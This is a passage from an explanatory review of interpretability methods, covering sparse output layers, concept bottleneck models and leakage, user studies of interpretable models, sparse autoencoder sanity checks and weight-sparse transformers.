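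The 63.0% is a group result, because each answer was a vote among two to five people, weighted by their confidence. The task was also easier than predicting a classification, because the researchers picked the three photographs from well-separated ranges of the model's probabilities, with one near the very top.

The five activations were drawn at random from those with substantial weights. The sparse layer used about 39 activations per class, so five were a sizeable share. The dense layer probably had hundreds with substantial weights, and five of those would reveal little about the class score even if each were perfectly clear. The sparse layer's advantage could therefore come from activations that are easier to understand or from having fewer left unseen, and the experiment can't separate the two. Someone with limited time benefits equally in either case.

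This study also used a different network from the one that scored 72.24%. Images generated from ordinary networks are often hard to interpret, so the researchers used a ResNet-50 trained to withstand small, deliberately misleading changes to its input. Such training tends to produce features that look more familiar to people. The network's accuracy was 61.2% with a dense output layer and 57.65% with the sparse layer used in the study. The robustness training lowered accuracy by about 13 points, and sparsity lowered it by less than four.

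### The "debiased" comment filter

People can also inspect a model to find unreported errors. Wong and colleagues tried this on two versions of the language model BERT that other researchers had trained to detect toxic comments. Toxic-BERT was known to treat mentions of religions, nationalities and sexual identities as signs of toxicity. Debiased-BERT was a later version whose training was meant to prevent this.

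The team fitted sparse output layers to both Toxic-BERT and Debiased-BERT and listed the words that most raised each selected activation. For Toxic-BERT, identity words made up 27% of the words behind the activations that counted towards toxicity. The known bias was much harder to see in the dense layer, where identity words made up 7.5% of the words for the ten activations with the largest weights. For Debiased-BERT, identity words no longer appeared as evidence of toxicity, but they made up 43% of the words behind the activations that counted against it. The training seemed to have reversed the bias instead of removing it.

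A list of words is only a hypothesis about what a model does, so the researchers tested it by editing the input. They added the word "christianity" to the end of toxic sentences that the sparse model had correctly flagged. The sparse model then classified 74.4% of them as non-toxic. The original dense layer, which had played no part in the selection, classified 62.2% of the same edited sentences as non-toxic.

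The edits show that the output depends on the added word, which reading the weights could not have established. The size of the effect is less certain. In the paper's three examples, the toxicity score started at 0.51 or 0.52, just above the threshold of 0.5, and fell by 0.03 to 0.06. Adding a neutral word to the same sentences would show how many classifications change just because the text is longer.

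Sparse layers helped people read image models too. Participants found that an activation linked to chain-link fences counted towards the class "ballplayer", and the researchers could make the network classify a photograph of something else as "ballplayer" by editing in a fence. For more than 30% of the sparse model's mistakes on ImageNet, the researchers could correct the prediction by setting a single activation to zero. When people were shown a picture of what that activation responds to, they said it matched the misclassified photograph 70.7% of the time, compared with 16.6% for a randomly chosen activation.

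### A new model with an unread network underneath

The sparse layer can be about as accurate as the layer it replaces and still make different predictions. With accuracies of 74.03% and 72.24%, the two could disagree on anywhere from about 2% to 54% of the images, depending on how much their errors overlap. The true figure is probably near the low end, because both layers use the same activations.

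If an organisation uses the sparse model, the weights people read are the ones used to make decisions. If it keeps using the original, people can only get ideas from the sparse layer about where to look, and they need to test each idea on the original. The 62.2% figure for the comment filter came from such a test.

In both cases the person reads only the last step. An activation that seems to detect fences is the result of nearly fifty earlier layers, and the sparse weights don't show how those layers compute it or what else might activate it. The hospital's formula had a similar weakness, since a doctor could read its six terms without realising that all of them measured tumour size. But the doctor could at least look up how the software calculates each texture measurement.

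### Concept bottlenecks

Concept bottleneck models address the naming problem by choosing named concepts in advance. They insert a layer in which each unit predicts whether one concept, such as a red beak or a forked tail, is present, and the output layer uses only those predictions. A person can then read a decision in words, and can correct a concept by hand to see whether the decision changes. The first models under this name, in 2020, needed people to label the concepts in the training images. Many later ones use concepts, sometimes thousands, generated by a language model, and a sparse output layer to limit how many concepts each decision depends on.

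The concept names describe the decision accurately only if each score carries information about its concept and nothing else. When a score carries other information too, researchers call this information leakage. According to *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), leakage makes a model harder to interpret and to correct by hand. It happens easily because a concept score is usually a number rather than a yes or no. Scores of 0.62 and 0.64 for "red beak" mean much the same to a person, but the output layer can use the difference to tell two species apart.

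*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) demonstrated leakage on artificial data whose concepts had no connection to the labels. A model that used numerical scores still classified accurately, which was possible only through leakage. When the model had to round its scores to yes or no, accuracy fell to about 50%, the level of guessing.

Concepts can even be random without reducing accuracy. Suppose a network has two activations and a class whose score is $2a_1 + a_2$. We add two "concepts" with arbitrary names, "loud music" and "Tuesday", and give them the scores $c_1 = a_1 + a_2$ and $c_2 = a_1 - a_2$. The output layer can recover the class score exactly as $1.5c_1 + 0.5c_2$, so accuracy is unchanged even though an explanation using these names is meaningless.

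Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, proved a general version of this. If a network has $d$ activations and each of $k$ concepts is a random mixture of them, the average squared error in reproducing any class score is at most

$$E(k) \le A\left(1 - \frac{k}{d}\right) \quad \text{for } k < d, \qquad E(k) = 0 \quad \text{for } k \ge d$$

where $A$ depends on the class score and on how much the activations vary. A network with 512 activations therefore loses nothing if it passes them through 512 random concepts, as long as the output layer may use all of them. High accuracy is no evidence that the concepts mean anything.

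### Limiting the concepts per decision

The theorem also suggests a remedy, which is to let each class score use only a few concepts. Such a score can't reconstruct all the activations, so random concepts should do badly. Srivastava and colleagues recommend comparing models at the same average number of nonzero output-layer weights per class. They suggest five, which they think users can easily inspect.

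The table shows accuracy with five concepts per class for random concepts, LF-CBM (a 2023 method), and VLG-CBM, the paper's own method. CLIP is a network trained to match images with captions.

| Images | Underlying network | Random | LF-CBM | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | CLIP | 67.6% | 84.1% | 88.6% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | CLIP | 18.0% | 52.9% | 59.7% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 41.5% | 60.3% | 73.2% |
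| Birds (200 species) | CLIP | 25.4% | 31.4% | 60.4% |
| Birds | ResNet-18 | 68.9% | 53.5% | 75.8% |

The limit usually hurts random concepts much more than real ones, but it doesn't make them useless. With ResNet-50, five random concepts reach 41.5% on ImageNet, which is surprisingly high for a dataset with 1,000 classes. In the last row, random concepts beat the real concepts of LF-CBM by 15 points, probably because the network in that row already separates the species well, so even random mixtures of its activations carry a lot of information about them.

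Srivastava and colleagues also repeated the test of reading only the largest weights, keeping the five largest per class in each bird model and counting how many predictions changed. For three earlier methods that did not limit the number of weights, between 49% and 98% of predictions changed. For VLG-CBM, only 0.12% changed, as expected, because the model was already limited to about five weights per class.

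This remedy looked weaker two years later, when De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) replaced VLG-CBM's concepts with random words in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*. VLG-CBM still came close to the full accuracy of the underlying network with only one or two concepts per decision. This happened because, when VLG-CBM labels its training images, it checks for a concept only in images of the classes that a language model has linked to that concept. If "forked tail" is linked to a single species, every image labelled with a forked tail shows that species, so a unit that learns to predict the label has learned to identify the species. Limiting the number of concepts can't prevent this when one concept is enough to identify the class.

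When De Santis and colleagues labelled every concept across all the images instead, accuracy dropped for both real concepts and random words. With about five concepts per decision, accuracy on the bird images was 69.1% using real concepts, only slightly higher than using random words.

Their own method takes its candidate concepts from the network itself, using the units of a sparse autoencoder. A language model names each unit and then labels about 1,000 images from all classes for it. An elastic net selects from the resulting concepts. The team counts the concepts in a decision as the smallest number that make up 95% of the total contribution to a class score, ignoring signs, and averages this count over images and classes. For example, if five concepts contribute 4, 3, 2, 0.6 and 0.4, the largest three make up 90% and the largest four 96%, so the count is four. Unlike the number of nonzero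 weights, this count can stay low when a class draws on many concepts but each image needs only a few.

At a count of five, the model classified 72.2% of ImageNet correctly, against 76.2% for the network it came from. Its accuracy was 73.7% against 76.7% on birds, and 72.8% against 79.4% on skin lesions. For one misclassified lesion, the explanation identified the concept "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests", and setting that concept to zero corrected the prediction.

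On birds, these concepts clearly beat random words at a count of three to five, but the two performed similarly from about ten upwards. This also casts doubt on a common summary figure, the average accuracy over limits of 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30, because five of those six limits are in the range where the meaning of the concepts made little difference. De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that a low count reduces leakage without eliminating it, and that the step from image to concept remains a black box. They know of no systematic way to check that a concept unit has learned what its name suggests.

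*Concept Flow Models* (2026) uses the model's structure to try to block leakage. It arranges the concepts in a hierarchy, where each decision point uses its own small set. The paper proves that random concepts then need to be about $m$ times as numerous as in a single layer, where $m$ is the number of decision points. This reduces the threat from random concepts, but a concept whose training labels reveal the class would still leak.

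Researchers can also measure leakage directly when they know the true concept values, by calculating how much more a predicted concept reveals about the class than its true value does. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) did this for four designs. The lowest score was 0.0017, compared with 0.0523 for an ordinary concept bottleneck, and it belonged to a design that predicts the class from the image instead of from its concepts. That design has almost no leakage because it doesn't use its concepts to make the decision, so they can't explain the decision either.

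### Does a short, visible model help its users?

The preference for five concepts rests on an assumption about people. The best-known test of such assumptions, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), predates most of the models above. It reports four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model.

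The researchers independently varied whether the model used two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and whether participants saw its coefficients or a black box. Everyone saw the same apartments with all eight features listed, and the models gave the same rounded prediction for almost all of them. Differences in behaviour could therefore come only from how the researchers presented the model.

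In the first experiment, 1,250 people saw ten ordinary apartments. They guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. As the researchers had expected, people who saw the two-feature model with its coefficients were the best at predicting its output. Those who saw all eight coefficients were the worst, doing worse even than people who saw a black-box model.

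Better simulation didn't lead to better decisions. The model was more accurate than the participants on the ordinary apartments, so they would have done best to follow it. People with the visible two-feature model strayed from its predictions as much as people with the eight-feature black box did from theirs. A later experiment measured how far people moved from a first guess towards the model's prediction, and again found no significant difference.

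The last two apartments tested whether people could catch a bad prediction. The model added \$350,000 for every bathroom and \$1,000 for every square foot, whatever else the apartment was like. One was an invented apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, and the model's prediction for it was far too high. People who could see the coefficients corrected the prediction less than people who couldn't. The second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

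This is the opposite of what advocates of readable models would predict, since the flaw was visible. The researchers suspected that a screen full of numbers distracted people from the odd apartment. Alternatively, guessing the model's output first may have anchored people to a high price. In the third experiment, people estimated all the prices themselves before they saw any model, and the disadvantage of visible coefficients did not appear.

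The fourth experiment dropped the guessing step to remove the anchor. The disadvantage came back, so anchoring can't be the whole explanation. Half of the 800 participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. With the warning, people corrected the model more, and those who saw the coefficients no longer differed significantly from those who didn't. This fits the distraction explanation and suggests an easy fix, which is to have software flag unusual cases.

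### Choosing the better of two models

Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, asked 796 people to judge which of two models would predict Airbnb prices more accurately. In each task, participants saw bar charts of the two models' most important features. One model was trained on listings from New York and the other on listings from Los Angeles. The test used New York listings, so the New York model was the right answer.

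The number of features in the chart varied from 1 to 19 and had no detectable effect on how often people chose correctly. On the log-odds scale, the estimated effect was 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.06.

The study also had a placebo, a chart of random numbers presented as feature importances. People who saw the weights of a lasso chose correctly 54.2% of the time, and people who saw the placebo 54.8%. The placebo should have given 50%, but Dinu and colleagues suspect that some participants just picked the model with the smaller error on the example shown, which was correct slightly more than half the time. Without the placebo, the lasso's 54.2% might have looked like a small benefit.

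This doesn't contradict the finding that people simulate small models better, because someone may be able to work out what a model will predict without being able to tell whether the prediction is good. The Los Angeles model was worse because of where its data came from, and even a short chart of feature weights doesn't show that.

Both studies tested members of the public on housing prices, using models they had not seen before. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues say that data scientists or experts in other fields might behave differently, as they did themselves when they designed the apartments that the model mispriced. They read its coefficients, noticed the \$350,000 per bathroom and worked out where the model would go wrong. The researchers who found the reversed bias in the comment filter worked in the same way. In each case, people with time and a reason to be suspicious used a short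 list of weights to decide what to test, whereas the participants had to notice the problem while pricing one apartment after another.

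## Sparse autoencoders as a source of candidates inside a network

A sparse output layer can only select from the network's existing activations, many of which are hard to name. A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated concepts, so a short list of neurons can mislead a reader as badly as the hospital's six texture measurements. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) replace the neurons with new candidates, each meant to match a single concept.

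### Why one neuron responds to several concepts

The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network may represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, meaning a pattern of activations across many neurons. The activations at any point in a text are then the sum of the directions for the concepts present there, each multiplied by how strongly that concept is present. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) gives the example of the word "Canada", whose activations might be the sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun".

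Two neurons can hold three concepts this way if the concepts' directions are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are spread evenly around a circle. The first neuron has an activation of 1 when the first concept is present and −0.5 when either of the others is, so it responds to all three. We can still recover which concept is present by taking the inner product of the activations with each direction. The result is 1 for the concept that is present and −0.5 for the other two, so setting negative results to zero leaves only the right one.

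This works only if few concepts are present at once. If the first two are present together, their directions add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the reading for each is 0.5 instead of 1. If all three are present, the directions sum to zero.

Larger spaces have room for more directions that barely overlap. Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, has 2,304 activations at each layer for every token (a word or part of a word). Two random directions in a space of that size typically have a cosine of about 0.02, positive or negative, where 0 means no overlap and 1 means the same direction. Tens of thousands of concepts could share those activations with little interference.

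Superposition is still a hypothesis. Some concepts don't seem to have a single direction, and researchers have found a few that a model arranges in a circle. Some researchers also dispute that neurons are as hard to interpret as this account implies.

### How an autoencoder builds its candidates

An SAE converts a network's activations into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activations from that list. If $x$ is the original activations, the two steps are

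$$a = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder, $W_{\text{enc}}$, computes one raw value for each latent. The rule $\sigma$ sets most of these values to zero, and the result is the latent activations $a$. Each column of the decoder, $W_{\text{dec}}$, is the direction that one latent adds to the rebuilt activations $\hat{x}$. The set of these directions is called the dictionary. The $b$ terms are constants.

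Training adjusts all of these numbers to reduce

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda_s\mathcal{L}_s + \lambda_p\mathcal{L}_p$$

where $\mathcal{L}_s$ charges for active latents and $\mathcal{L}_p$ revives latents that have stopped firing. The designs differ mainly in how they produce the zeros:

- The earliest SAEs for language models set negative values to zero and penalised the sum of the activations, as the lasso penalises coefficients.
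- TopK keeps the $k$ largest values for each input and needs no sparsity penalty.
- BatchTopK keeps the largest values across a whole batch of inputs, so $k$ is only an average and a complicated input can use more latents than a simple one.
- JumpReLU keeps a value unchanged if it exceeds a threshold learned for that latent. It still needs a sparsity penalty during training.

TopK with $k = 2$ and JumpReLU with thresholds of 1 both turn raw values of 3, 1.5, 0.8 and −0.2 into 3, 1.5, 0 and 0. Unlike the lasso, neither shrinks the values it keeps.

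Rebuilding one input is a sparse regression in which the activations are the outcomes, the dictionary's directions are the candidates, and the active latents are the selected set. Unlike in ordinary regression, training also determines the candidates, and the encoder computes the selected set in a single calculation instead of searching for it. One typical setup for Gemma-2-2B has 73,728 candidates for 2,304 outcomes, an even larger ratio than in the hospital's data.

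### What fires, and what an analyst picks

SAE research involves two separate selections of latents. The autoencoder selects latents for each input, without regard to any task, and may use 160 for one token. An analyst then selects latents for a task, such as telling positive film reviews from negative ones, and may keep five of 73,728. A low L0, meaning few active latents per input, doesn't make the analyst's list short, because different inputs activate different latents.

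Sparse probing is a simple way for an analyst to select latents for a concept. It ranks the latents by how much their average activation differs between examples with and without the concept, keeps the top few, and fits a linear classifier to them. If one latent is enough to detect the concept, researchers take this as evidence that the SAE has isolated it.

The lasso can also make this selection, as Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, demonstrate. They wanted to find out what makes readers click on a headline, what separates Republican from Democratic speeches, and what predicts a restaurant's rating. Their method works as follows:

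1. Convert each text into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that summarises it, and train a TopK autoencoder on the embeddings.
2. Fit a lasso that predicts the outcome from the latents, adjusting $\lambda$ until exactly the desired number of latents remains.
3. For each selected latent, show a language model ten texts that activate it strongly and ten that activate it weakly, and ask for a concept that separates them. Repeat this several times and keep the description that best classifies 200 other texts.

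The descriptions serve as the hypotheses. For headlines, one hypothesis was that mentioning surprise or shock raises engagement, and another was that asking the reader a question lowers it.

The lasso selects latents, but the hypothesis is about the description, which may not match the latent exactly. Movva and colleagues prove a limit on how much this matters. Let $Z$ record whether the latent fires and $\hat{Z}$ whether the text contains the described concept. $S$ is the absolute difference in average outcome between texts where this is so and texts where it isn't, for outcomes between 0 and 1. Then

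$$|S(\hat{Z}) - S(Z)| \le \frac{1 - \min(\text{recall},\ \text{precision})}{\min(\Pr[\hat{Z} = 0],\ \Pr[Z = 0])}$$

Recall is the share of texts activating the latent that contain the concept, and precision is the share of texts containing the concept that activate the latent. Suppose that the latent and the concept each occur in 5% of texts, and that texts activating the latent score 0.2 higher than other texts. If recall and precision are both 0.9, the right-hand side is 0.1 / 0.95, or about 0.11, so texts containing the concept score at least 0.09 higher than texts without it. If both are 0.75, the right-hand side is 0.26, and the concept might not predict the score.

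The method produced 60 hypotheses for the three datasets, and 45 were statistically significant on texts the researchers had set aside for this evaluation, including 4,400 pairs of headlines. Three other methods each produced at most 24 significant hypotheses. Analysts can also check latents with knockoffs, as Enkhbayar did with film reviews.

The results are still associations. In the headline study, the website showed each reader one of two headlines at random, but the two could differ in many ways at once, so the study doesn't establish whether the mention of surprise caused the clicks. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) partly addresses this by conditioning the selection on other variables that the researcher names. Neither method shows which features a network uses.

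### Too few active latents

Training a sparse autoencoder involves choosing L0, the number of latents that may fire on each input. A lower L0 gives a shorter list of latents and a less accurate reconstruction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso show that setting L0 too low also makes the latents wrong, although researchers often treat the choice as a matter of taste.

Their main test used artificial activations with 50 known features in 100 dimensions. The features didn't overlap, and on average 11 were active at a time, so the true L0 was 11. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned all 50 features. With an L0 of 18, many latents were still right but others mixed several features. With an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture.

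The training objective rewards these mixtures. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while an SAE that the researchers built from the true features had an error of 4.88 at the same L0.

A small example from Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, with concept names added here, shows why. Suppose 40% of texts activate only "dog", 40% activate both "dog" and "puppy", and 20% activate neither. Each concept has a strength of 1, and their directions don't overlap. The SAE has two latents, but only one may fire at a time.

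If the latents match the two concepts, the SAE rebuilds the dog texts perfectly but misses half of every puppy text, an error of 1, so the average error is 0.4. Tilting the "dog" latent so that its direction is 0.6 parts dog to 0.4 parts puppy lowers the average to 0.15, with an error of 0.31 on dog texts and 0.08 on puppy texts. The SAE could even reach zero error with one latent for "dog" and another for "dog and puppy together", but then no latent would represent "puppy" by itself.

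An SAE that may use too few features per input can move away from the true dictionary even when training starts there. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that if some inputs contain more features than the SAE may use, some small change to the true dictionary always lowers the error. In a test with five features and a true L0 of 2, they started an SAE at the correct solution with an L0 of 1.8, and training moved it away. The latents for four of the features gained a positive component of the fifth when it tended to occur with them, and a negative component when it tended not to. In the same way, a latent for French poetry might include a negative component of Harry Potter.

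The proof requires only that features sometimes occur together, but uncorrelated features didn't mix in the experiments. This is likely because the proof covers SAEs without constants, while a trained SAE can use its constants to supply the average amount of a missing feature.

These results undermine the common practice of comparing SAEs by plotting reconstruction error against L0 and preferring the lower curve. When L0 is too low, a perfect dictionary would have a higher error than a flawed one, so reconstruction error is as poor a guide here as it was for choosing the lasso's $\lambda$.

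Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest a check that doesn't require knowing the true features. If many latents have absorbed part of the same feature, their directions will resemble one another. The check therefore averages the absolute cosine over all pairs of the $h$ directions $w_i$ in the dictionary:

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{1}{\binom{h}{2}}\sum_{i<j}|\cos(w_i, w_j)|$$

If two latents each have a cosine of 0.3 with a shared feature and don't otherwise overlap, their cosine with each other is 0.09. An analyst trains SAEs at a range of L0 values and looks for the lowest average cosine between latents. In the 50-feature test, the lowest average occurred at the true L0 of 11.

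On Gemma-2-2B and a small Llama model, the average rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, and sparse probing worked best near the same point. Most public SAEs with a reported L0 have one below 100, so many probably mix concepts. The right L0 also depends on the number of latents. In the 50-feature test, an SAE with 25 latents did best at an L0 of about 7.6.

The researchers recommend the check for ruling out L0 values that are clearly too low, since the curve can be nearly flat over a wide range above them. A single L0 may also be too high for some latents and too low for others. JumpReLU handles this better because each latent has its own threshold. A low average overlap can't show that a dictionary is right, because random directions in a large space also barely overlap.

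### Comparison with partly random autoencoders

Setting L0 correctly isn't enough when there are many more features than dimensions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations from 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average. They trained four types of SAE on these activations, using the correct number of latents (3,200) and the correct L0 (20).

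In the more realistic version, some features occurred far more often than others. Each of the four autoencoder types accounted for about 71% of the variance in the activations, which many researchers would consider a reasonable reconstruction. Yet TopK recovered only 43% of the true features, and BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka (a design that arranges latents in a hierarchy) recovered only 7–9%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent.

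The contrast was greater when every feature was equally common. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features, while BatchTopK recovered three out of 3,200 but still accounted for about 67% of the variance. A feature counted as recovered if some latent had a cosine above 0.8 with it.

A wrong dictionary can reconstruct well because 3,200 directions cover 100 dimensions densely. The closest of 3,200 random directions has a cosine of about 0.34 with any given vector, so it accounts for about 12% of the vector's squared length. Twenty such directions, added one at a time, can account for most of the squared length. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's main test was much easier, since 50 features in 100 dimensions needn't overlap.

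Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with versions that had to keep some of their random starting values. They built three baselines:

- The frozen decoder keeps its random directions throughout training. Only the encoder and the constants learn.
- The soft-frozen decoder lets each direction move, but pushes it back whenever its cosine with its random starting point falls below 0.8.
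- The frozen encoder keeps the random weights that determine which texts activate each latent. The thresholds and the decoder still learn.

On Gemma-2-2B, the baselines scored close to the trained SAE on three standard measures: 0.87 versus 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 versus 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 versus 0.72 on causal editing. In the interpretability test, one language model writes a description of a latent, and another uses it to guess which of 100 passages activate that latent. The score is the share of correct guesses. Causal editing tests whether changing latents can, for example, make the model place Paris in Japan while it still says that Parisians speak French.

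These figures are for the best baseline on each measure, and no single baseline matched the trained SAE on all of them. The table shows results for BatchTopK at an L0 of 160.

| Version | Variance accounted for | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
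| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Guessing scores 0.5 on the probing tasks, so the trained SAE's 0.03 lead with one latent is a larger share of the possible improvement than it looks. Its lead is larger with five latents. Korznikov and colleagues also tested for significance across two language models, using three training runs of each version. The trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on one-latent probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing.

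The soft-frozen decoder can also move well toward true features. A direction that must keep a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can still have a cosine of about 0.6 with a true feature, compared with about 0.02 by chance. The encoder is free to learn in both the soft-frozen and frozen decoder baselines. Interpretability and probing depend on when a latent fires, which the encoder determines, so the frozen encoder is the strictest baseline for both. Only about 30% of the frozen-encoder baseline's latents scored above 0.7 on interpretability, so the trained SAE has clearly learned something about which texts belong together.

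Even so, a random encoder's best latent detected concepts with 64% accuracy, and someone who saw only that figure might have concluded that the SAE had isolated them. Korznikov and colleagues point out that some of an SAE's tens of thousands of latents will match a concept by chance. A selected latent therefore needs to be compared with random ones, just as a gene list does.

Another weakness of the causal editing score is that an edit that does nothing would score about 0.5, because the score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same. At a later layer of Gemma-2-2B, the trained SAE scored 0.51 and every baseline scored between 0.49 and 0.51, so the measure couldn't have revealed a good dictionary at that layer.

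Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the measures rather than a judgment of SAEs. They ask researchers who propose a new SAE to train the three baselines on the same data and with the same settings, and to report the differences.

### Autoencoders on networks that have learned nothing

Another test randomises the network instead of the SAE. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the trained weights of the Pythia language models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with random numbers of similar size. They then trained SAEs on the resulting activations and had a language model describe 100 latents from each SAE.

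In many settings, especially with the larger models, the descriptions predicted the latents' activity about as well as they did for the trained network. The scores fell almost to chance only when the researchers gave each word a new random code every time it appeared, so that even the input carried no consistent information.

Text has a sparse structure before any network processes it, because each passage uses only a few of all possible words. Random layers can preserve this structure. If the input is a sum of a few directions, multiplying it by a random matrix gives a sum of the same number of new directions, which an SAE can find. A latent that fires whenever "Tuesday" appears is easy to describe, but it isn't evidence that the network has learned anything.

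The SAEs did differ in how many distinct tokens activated each latent. Heap and colleagues measured this by entropy, which is zero if a single token accounts for all of a latent's activation and 3 bits if eight tokens share it equally. Entropy stayed low in the random networks but rose in later layers of the trained network, as one would expect if latents there respond to more abstract concepts.

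Heap and his co-authors conclude that a high average score doesn't prove that an SAE has found learned features, but they don't claim that SAEs fail to find them in trained networks. They mention earlier work on chess, where SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. A useful chess concept such as a fork isn't a token in the input, so a random network can't simply carry it over from there.

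### Different seeds, and plain probes

If an SAE finds a network's real features, retraining it from a different random start should give the same ones. Paulo and Belrose found in 2025 that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features, and Korznikov and colleagues cite their work as evidence that the method is highly sensitive to its starting values. The lasso's lists are similarly unstable, but with SAEs the candidates themselves change, so the analyst can't compare the two lists by name.

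Korznikov and colleagues' training records suggest one reason. After 5% of training, a JumpReLU SAE already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, and most of its directions were still close to their random starting points. Suppose two latents from different runs both track the same feature, but each unit-length direction still has a random component of length 0.8 and a feature component of length 0.6. The random components barely overlap, so the cosine between the two latents is only about 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and a comparison of directions would probably count them as different. Comparing the texts that activate each latent is a fairer test. An analyst can also train several SAEs and trust only the latents that reappear, as in stability selection for variables.

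For a concept that someone can label, a linear probe is a simpler alternative to an SAE. The probe is a classifier trained directly on the network's activations. Kantamneni and colleagues compared the two in 2025 on over 100 tasks. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's summary of the result, SAEs did worse than supervised baselines.

It isn't surprising that probes on SAE latents fall short of plain probes, because latents are computed from the activations and can't contain information that the activations lack. An SAE also discards whatever it fails to reconstruct. It could still help if its latents matched the concept so well that a classifier needed fewer labelled examples. Some of the shortfall may come from setting L0 too low, since probing improved as L0 approached 200, but that doesn't show that an SAE with a well-chosen L0 would match a plain probe.

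Google DeepMind's interpretability team also reported negative results on practical tasks in March 2025 and gave SAE research a lower priority.

### Finding what nobody thought to look for

Training a probe requires naming the concept first. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that the difference between known and unknown concepts explains much of the conflict over SAEs. They say SAEs may be less effective for acting on known concepts, which most of the negative results tested, but are especially powerful for discovering unknown ones. They list auditing and safety among the uses where such discovery matters.

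One such use is comparing the outputs of different language models. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used latents to generate hypotheses about how models' responses differ, then measured how much more often each described property occurred. Grok-4's responses included requests for more context or details far more often than GPT-5's (a difference of 45.6, apparently in percentage points). GPT-OSS-120B's responses contained corrupted characters much more often than those of a Qwen model (a difference of 35.4). Few people would have trained a probe for corrupted characters, but anyone can check for them after seeing the latent.

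SAEs can help find a model's errors in the same way. Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, built a tool that links each latent to a text classifier's mistakes. In their example, a latent in a news classifier responds to sports statistics. The tool shows passages that activate it and a table of those articles' correct and predicted topics. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) looks for cues that distinguish AI-written text from human writing, and reports that the cues make strong classifiers.

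A flawed dictionary does much less harm in these uses than in a claim about a network's inner workings. If a latent mixes two concepts, or would disappear with another seed, the analyst may get a poor hypothesis and waste time checking it. A hypothesis that holds up on new texts is useful whether or not the latent was one of the network's real features. But a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that a model has no hidden problem. The SAEs in the realistic artificial test missed most of the rare features, and a dangerous behaviour may well be rare.

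## Networks trained with sparse weights

A sparse autoencoder can rebuild a network's activations well from the wrong features. Another approach is to make the network itself sparse, so that each neuron has only a few connections and a person can follow them one by one. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried this at OpenAI on small language models trained on Python code.

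### Keeping one weight in a thousand

The models are transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. A transformer keeps a list of numbers, called channels, for each token, and each layer in turn reads some channels and adds to others. Attention layers move information between tokens. They alternate with MLP layers, which contain ordinary neurons and process each token separately. Most of the team's models had eight layers of each type and 2,048 channels.

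Training works as follows:

1. Start with a dense network, in which any weight can be nonzero, and update the weights in the usual way.
2. After each update, keep the largest weights in each matrix, ignoring signs, and set the rest to zero.
3. Lower the number kept little by little, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remains.
4. Train the network at that level until the end.

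The second step resembles the repeated thresholding that recovered the Lorenz equations, except that a weight set to zero can become nonzero again. The training software still calculates a change for every zero weight, and a large enough change puts that weight among the ones kept.

The team also kept only about a quarter of the activations at each point. They made one exception to sparsity, a full table that scores every possible next token given the last one. The table is easy to read, and because it covers common pairs of tokens, the sparse weights don't have to store them.

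Increasing the sparsity of a fixed-size model shrank its circuits but made its predictions worse. Widening the model while holding the number of nonzero weights constant improved both, probably because those weights could be placed among more possible connections.

### Finding the circuit for a task

A circuit is the subset of a network's parts and connections that suffices for a given behaviour. The team wrote 20 small tasks, each a choice between two continuations of a piece of code. One task is choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string. Another is choosing between `.add` and `+=`, depending on whether a variable holds a set or a string.

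For each task, they searched for a small circuit by pruning:

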